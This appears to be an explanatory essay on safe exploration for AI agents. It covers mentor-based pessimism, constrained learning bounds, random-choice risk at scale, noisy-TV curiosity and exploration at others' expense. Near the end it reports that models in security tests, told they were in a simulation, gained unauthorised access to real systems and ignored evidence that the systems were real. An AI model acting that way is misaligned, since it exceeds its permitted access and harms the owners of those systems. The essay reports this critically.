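In Loh and colleagues' game, players could pay to look for a bomb before deciding whether to gamble. An agent can do something similar by asking a person about an action before trying it. Each question takes some of the person's time, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

*Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method called Parenting, which treats the agent as a child who knows little about the world and at first asks its parent many questions. This comparison influenced the design, but it comes from everyday intuition rather than an experiment.

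Before acting, the agent asks a question with probability

pᶠ

where f is the number of questions it has already asked in the same situation and p is a number just below 1. With p at 0.9, the agent always asks the first time. After 10 questions it asks about 35 percent of the time, and after 20 about 12 percent. The agent becomes less cautious as a situation becomes familiar, whether or not the outcomes have surprised it.

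Each question asks the person which of two possible actions is better, and Kazantzidis and colleagues added a yes-or-no warning about whether either action is unsafe. Without the warning, the agent couldn't tell a slow route from a fatal one, because the person would prefer the alternative in both cases. If the person gives a warning, the agent asks the hypothetical queries of the title, which are about other actions it could take from the same place, since there are often more dangers near the first. The agent also remembers dangerous combinations of actions, such as left and right on a narrow bridge, and treats them as potentially dangerous elsewhere.

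The simulated test was a small island where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The agent received no points and learned only from the person's answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that it entered the water significantly less often during training than agents using earlier methods based on human preferences. People from a range of backgrounds also trained a real mobile robot in a few minutes. In that test, the hypothetical queries improved safety and slightly reduced the training time, even though they added questions.

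This approach reduces accidents but does not rule them out. The person must recognise danger and answer correctly, which could require an expert for a task such as flying a helicopter. The agent must also be able to stop while it waits for an answer, so a self-driving car in traffic would need some other protection.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. It starts with the most probable model and adds others until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, β, such as 95 percent. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

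An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what is possible. At each step, the agent samples one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor, much as in Thompson sampling, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case result is zero whatever action it takes.

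Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads is worth 1 point and tails half a point, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it to avoid that event. One of the models the agent considers matches the real world until the event happens, then gives no reward ever again. The agent can't have seen any evidence against this model, because the model has matched the real world so far. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent has to guard against, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent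 will choose something else or leave the decision to the mentor.

The chance that the agent causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is its initial belief in the no-reward version, as a fraction of w. If both are 0.01, keeping the chance below 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.999999. The agent would have to guard against the worst world in a set covering 99.9999 percent of its belief. Letting the mentor make the early decisions would help, because by the time the agent took over, it would have a stronger belief in the true model.

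The result covers any new event the agent's models can detect, so it limits beneficial discoveries as well as disasters. It also depends on a mentor who doesn't cause the disaster. The calculations are infeasible in a complicated world, and the proof doesn't establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The method grew out of earlier mathematical work on idealised agents and Thompson sampling, so its resemblance to a careful apprentice isn't evidence that human findings transfer to AI agents.

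### Does caution have to slow learning?

Mahajan and Seymour suggest that the safety-efficiency trade-off may be fundamental, and cite two mathematical papers in support. One of them, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020), studies agents whose objective depends on how much their total reward varies as well as on its average. These agents weight each possible total reward R by exp(βR). The risk parameter β, which is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's β, is negative for a risk-averse agent.

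With β at −1, an attempt that earns nothing counts about 22,000 times as much as one that earns 10 points. The agent's estimates can therefore depend on outcomes it has hardly ever seen. Fei and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm that otherwise learns at the usual rate, regret must grow exponentially with the strength of the agent's attitude to risk and the length of the task. This holds whether the agent avoids risk or seeks it, so the extra regret is not specific to caution.

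Mahajan and Seymour also cite *ReLOAD* as showing that stricter limits on harm inevitably slow learning. But the paper's main result is a different one, a training method that stops an agent from swinging between pursuing reward and staying safe.

Better support comes from work on how many attempts an agent needs in a constrained decision process. Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy after roughly this many attempts, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors:

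S·A·H³/ε² if the policy may slightly exceed the budget for harm

S·A·H⁵/(ε²·ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget at all

S is the number of possible situations, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an attempt, and ε (epsilon) is how far the policy may fall short of the best one. The slack ζ (zeta) is the difference between the budget and the harm caused by the safest policy.

When small violations are acceptable, the number of attempts an agent needs grows at the same rate as for an agent with no limit on harm. When the limit is strict, the number also depends on the slack, which is the gap between the limit and the average harm caused by the safest possible policy. Suppose that policy causes 0.5 collisions per trip on average. Lowering the limit from 1 collision to 0.6 reduces the slack from 0.5 to 0.1, and the agent then needs 25 times as many attempts.

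A better algorithm couldn't avoid this dependence on the slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proved a matching lower limit for a closely related type of task. According to Liu and colleagues, that limit applies even to an agent that can test any action in any situation without first having to reach that situation.

However, the strict limit applies only to the agent's final policy. The agent may exceed the budget while learning, and the algorithm starts with favourable guesses about both rewards and harm to encourage exploration. The proof therefore shows that agents need longer to find a strictly safe policy. It doesn't show that they learn more slowly if they cause less harm while learning.

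Simulations test that question more directly, and their results differ. In Mahajan and colleagues' grid, a moderate fixed weight on fear reduced pain but increased the number of steps the learner needed. In Gehring and Precup's helicopter task, cautious agents learned faster. The results probably differ because a crash ended the helicopter's flight, so agents that crashed less often had more flying time to learn from. Painful squares did not stop the learner in the grid, so avoiding them gave it no extra experience.

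## Which human findings do not carry over to AI agents?

Some habits that help people in laboratory games would be dangerous or wasteful in an AI agent. A player who picks the wrong slot machine loses a few points, but an agent may act on systems that people depend on, and thousands of copies may act at once.

### Random choice across many copies

Random exploration can help people discover that an option that looks worse is actually better, but it can also lead to choices that nobody should make. Softmax gives every available action some chance of being chosen, however harmful. Mahajan and Seymour warn of "potentially dangerous random exploration" early in learning, before an agent has accurate estimates of what its actions do.

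Suppose noise leads to a harmful slip once in 100,000 choices. For a person who makes 10,000 such choices, the chance of at least one slip is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. If copies of one agent make a billion choices at the same rate, they will make about 10,000 slips. To keep the chance of even one slip below 1 percent, the rate would have to fall to about one in 100 billion.

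Softmax can reach such a low rate, but only if the agent already knows how bad the harmful action is. With two actions and a temperature of 5 points, the harmful action must look about 58 points worse than the other to be chosen once in 100,000 times, and about 127 points worse to be chosen once in 100 billion. A designer could create that gap with a large penalty, but not for a harm that neither the designer nor the agent has foreseen. With 100 possible actions and an ε of 0.001, epsilon-greedy choice picks each action at random once in 100,000 choices, regardless of the action's penalty or what the agent knows about it.

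The arithmetic shows that designers can't learn from a laboratory experiment whether a given amount of noise is safe. The original Horizon Task experiment included 9,920 games, so a slip that happens once in 100,000 choices would probably not have happened on any of the first free choices. The arithmetic doesn't show that agents make more mistakes than people, since 100,000 people making 10,000 choices each would also make about 10,000 slips. Developers have the advantage that they can correct every copy after the first slip, but this helps only if they notice the slip and it hasn't already done lasting damage.

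Random exploration does no harm when every available action is harmless. An agent can explore at random in a simulation, and a designer can remove forbidden actions before the random draw. This works if the simulation is isolated and the list of permitted actions is correct. The list also has to account for sequences, since two actions that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

### Habits that save memory and effort

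When total uncertainty was very high, Abir and colleagues' players chose the table they knew better, perhaps to save mental effort. An ideal learner would choose based on the difference in uncertainty between the tables, regardless of the total. A program can easily store every card it has seen, so if limited memory explains the habit, an agent that copied it would collect information more slowly without any benefit. Random exploration may have a similar origin, since it could partly make up for people's difficulty in calculating the value of information.

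However, agents also have computational limits. Even in the card task, planning the best sequence of choices for a whole round is intractable, so Abir and colleagues considered only strategies that optimise learning for the next card. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, describe a harder version of the problem in agents that use large neural networks to predict their surroundings. Calculating exactly how much a plan would teach such an agent requires averaging over all the settings its network might plausibly have, which is not feasible.

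A common shortcut is to train several networks on the same experience and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This creates a capacity limit of its own. With eight networks, the agent can learn at most which one predicts best, which is only three bits of information. Joseph and colleagues point out that a single observation could provide all of that information, leaving no reward for exploring later in the plan. They avoided this by using a simpler measure that records only how similar the networks' disagreements are at different steps.

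Agents therefore need shortcuts, but the right ones depend on each agent's limits. A person may run out of memory after a few cards, while a program with a perfect record may run out of computing time. Researchers can check whether a human habit comes from a particular limit by removing it. Brown and colleagues did this by keeping past outcomes on the screen, which seemed to make their students more willing to seek information. An agent with a complete record is more like those students than the ones who had to remember the outcomes.

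### The noisy television

Participants in Modirshanechi and colleagues' maze kept returning to a group of images that followed no order. Machine-learning researchers call a similar failure in artificial agents the noisy-television problem. Many curious agents receive an extra reward for observations they fail to predict. This reward normally draws them towards things they can learn about, and fades as their predictions improve. But an agent watching random static on a television never learns to predict the next picture, so the reward never fades and the agent may stay there.

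*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the noisy-TV problem back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents consistently reached the maze's reward after long training.

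A grid used in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows why the reward never runs out. Half of the cells are learnable, and each of the others shows 200 pixels that are randomly on or off at every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is one half, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total error on a random cell can't fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, one of Schmidhuber's 1991 methods still had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, about the same as the lowest possible error on the random ones.

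One remedy, which also dates from 1991, is to reward improvement instead of error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a modern version with this reward:

reward = log(error expected before the last update) − log(error now)

If an update halves the agent's error, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. When the agent predicts static, its error stays the same, so the reward is about zero. A second network estimates the average earlier error, because with a single lucky or unlucky prediction the reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something.

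Hou and colleagues compared this method with six others using a simulated car that had to explore a hilly landscape. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the environment each method explored, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent gets a reward for | Without noise | With noise |
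|---|---|---|
| Improvement in its predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from situations it remembers | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Change from one situation to the next | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error for things it can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

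Agents rewarded for improvement lost the least performance when noise was added, but they ranked only fifth without it. Their six-point lead over agents rewarded for disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because their results varied by about 15 points between runs. The evidence was stronger in a three-dimensional maze, where Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times and agents rewarded for improvement explored most widely in both noisy versions.

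Hou and colleagues took the idea from research showing that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. That finding suggested a remedy for a fault that another experiment found in people. The kind of noise may explain the difference. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that their participants could bring up new images by clicking, which is more like changing channels or scrolling through social media than passively watching static.

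Disagreement among networks works for another reason. Networks trained on static all learn to predict the average picture, so they stop disagreeing even though their predictions remain wrong. Joseph and colleagues added a noisy television to three tasks in a simulated grid. Methods without several networks almost never succeeded, while their method and an earlier one based on disagreement kept solving the tasks. Without the television, however, one of the simpler methods solved one task about twice as often as theirs, so protection against noise can reduce performance when there is no noise.

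Whether noise appears to distract an agent can also depend on what the test measures. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) visited every position in a large grid that included a noisy region, but full coverage doesn't show how much time it wasted there. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured that time and found that an agent with a novelty reward spent about two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a goal. The two agents' success rates, however, fell by similar amounts, about 11 and 8 percent.

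These remedies make the noisy television manageable in simple tests, although Hou and colleagues still consider robust exploration an open problem. The remedies also address only wasted time. An agent rewarded for learning may learn a great deal by breaking something in a new way, so even a curiosity reward that ignores noise needs a separate limit on harm.

### Stakes that nobody states

Experimenters tell participants a lot about what depends on their choices, such as how many choices remain, which payouts would end a round or, in Modirshanechi and colleagues' maze, how much money each goal is worth. An agent may receive only an instruction and have to work out for itself what an action could damage, who would be harmed and whether anyone could repair the damage.

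Constrained methods limit harm but don't remove this problem. Mahajan and Seymour note that these methods need an explicit, measurable cost and a budget. If the software assigns zero cost to deleting a customer's only copy of a file, the agent can delete it and stay within its budget.

Small errors about the stakes can matter more than the choice of exploration rule. Suppose an action earns an agent 10 points. It does no harm in a simulation, but it does 10,000 points of damage to a real system. If the agent is 99 percent sure it is in a simulation, the action is worth 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, or −90 points on average. The agent should take the action only if the chance that the system is real is less than one in 1,000.

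Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described real cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During security tests, models told they were in a simulation gained unauthorised access to real systems and tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also found that the models were willing to risk harm to complete their tasks, so mistaken beliefs about the stakes were only part of the problem.

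It would often help for developers to tell an agent what is at stake, but in these incidents the instructions themselves were wrong. It would be safer for the agent to treat a system as real unless it has very strong evidence otherwise, and to ask when it can't tell. Treating a simulation as real usually wastes some time, while an agent that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation can cause damage.

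People also have to infer the stakes outside the laboratory, and can get them wrong, so this is partly a difference between experiments and ordinary life. It still limits what designers can apply to agents, because researchers measured information bonuses and decision noise when participants knew roughly how bad a mistake would be. An experiment in which players had to work out from clues whether a loss was real would be closer to an agent's situation.

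### Exploring at other people's expense

In most bandit tasks, the choices are few and low-stakes, the player can recover from a bad one, and nobody else is harmed. A widely used agent, however, may learn from mistakes that harm its users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) describes exploration by online services as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who may be shown an option of unknown quality so that the service can make better choices for others later.

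A long horizon can make almost any such loss look worthwhile. Suppose a service tries an option on 100 users, who lose an average of 5 points each, and the trial has a 27 percent chance of leading to an improvement worth 1 point to each of a million later users. The users in the trial lose 500 points in total, and the later users gain 270,000 on average. The trial would still look worthwhile if each of the 100 users lost 2,000 points. People in the Horizon Task also explore more when they have more choices left, but they bear the losses themselves and use what they learn. An agent that copied this habit across a million users would need a limit on how much it could harm any one of them.

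Studies of gambling suggest that people don't always protect others as carefully as themselves. Moral hazard arises when someone else will bear the bad consequences of a person's decisions. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* (2015) gives the example of locking a friend's door less carefully than one's own, and attributes the restraint people do show to concern for their reputation. A designer can't assume that an agent has a similar reason to hold back.

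People's caution also depends on who is at risk. In *Gambling on others' health* (2024), a survey about treating diseases, people chose the sure option less often for a stranger and were most cautious for someone they loved. The researchers had expected more caution for strangers. However, these were gambles that gave people no chance to learn by trying the options.

In *Self-relevance dynamically biases exploration and exploitation in value-based decisions*, Selvaraj, Golubickis and colleagues (2026) studied learning more directly by asking people to play a restless four-armed bandit either for themselves or for their best friend. The analysis included 179 people who gained points and 143 others who lost them. When people faced losses, they made noisier choices and repeated their last choice more often for a friend than for themselves. The information bonus did not reliably differ.

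In the loss version, people playing for a friend were more conservative at first and chose the best option slightly more often, but later in the game those playing for themselves did better, by up to about 10 percentage points. The results are hard to apply to real harm because everyone received the same hourly pay and the friend gained or lost nothing. The paper also seems to contain a copying error, since the statistics for points lost in the second experiment are identical to those for points gained in the first. The findings about choices and noise don't depend on those figures.

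When the harm was real, people's choices for others did not become more random. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) had 36 people learn to avoid electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. In each trial, the first choice usually led to one pair of pictures, but about 30 percent of the time it led to another. The second choice then brought a shock or no shock. At the end, the participants and the strangers received a tenth of the shocks that had accumulated for them.

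Suppose a first choice leads to the unusual pair and then to a shock. A person who keeps the structure of the task in mind would tend to repeat that choice, because it normally leads to the other pair. A person who learns only from results would avoid it. People did some of each, but they relied more on results alone when the shocks were for the stranger. On a scale from 0 (using only results) to 1 (using only the structure), they scored 0.45 for the stranger and 0.55 for themselves, mostly because they switched more often after a shock to the stranger. This switching looks more like an automatic retreat from an action that has just hurt someone than like exploration, though an observer might confuse the two.

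It is unclear whether an agent should copy this retreat. It could stop an agent from repeating a harmful action before it understands what caused the harm. But it could make the agent abandon a good action because of one unlucky result, as in the hot stove effect. In Lockwood and colleagues' task, keeping the structure in mind did not lead to better outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse an agent would do by retreating in tasks where it does.

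In both learning experiments, the friend or stranger who suffered from the player's bad choices also benefited from what the player learned. In an online service, one person can get the bad outcome while others benefit from what is learned. *Exploring new technologies for the future generation* (2024) tested a different split, in which people bore the losses from their own exploration and anonymous successors benefited. They did not explore more than people without successors, but with only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. None of the three studies tested how much people explore when they benefit from the information and someone else bears the losses.

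Refusing to explore can also harm other people. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some groups of patients may bear more of the burden of exploration than others. But it adds that if doctors always gave each patient the treatment that currently looked best, they would learn more slowly, and the lack of information could also cause unfairness. An absolute ban on exploration that might disadvantage anyone would therefore protect today's patients but could leave later ones worse off.

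An agent can sometimes learn about many options without deliberately giving any user a worse one. If users differ enough, the option that looks best varies from user to user, so the agent tries many options even if it always picks the one that looks best for the current user. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* identifies conditions under which this greedy choice is enough. Under the same conditions, the harm that one group of users can cause another by being present almost disappears. Without that variety among users, in some cases no algorithm can avoid this harm.
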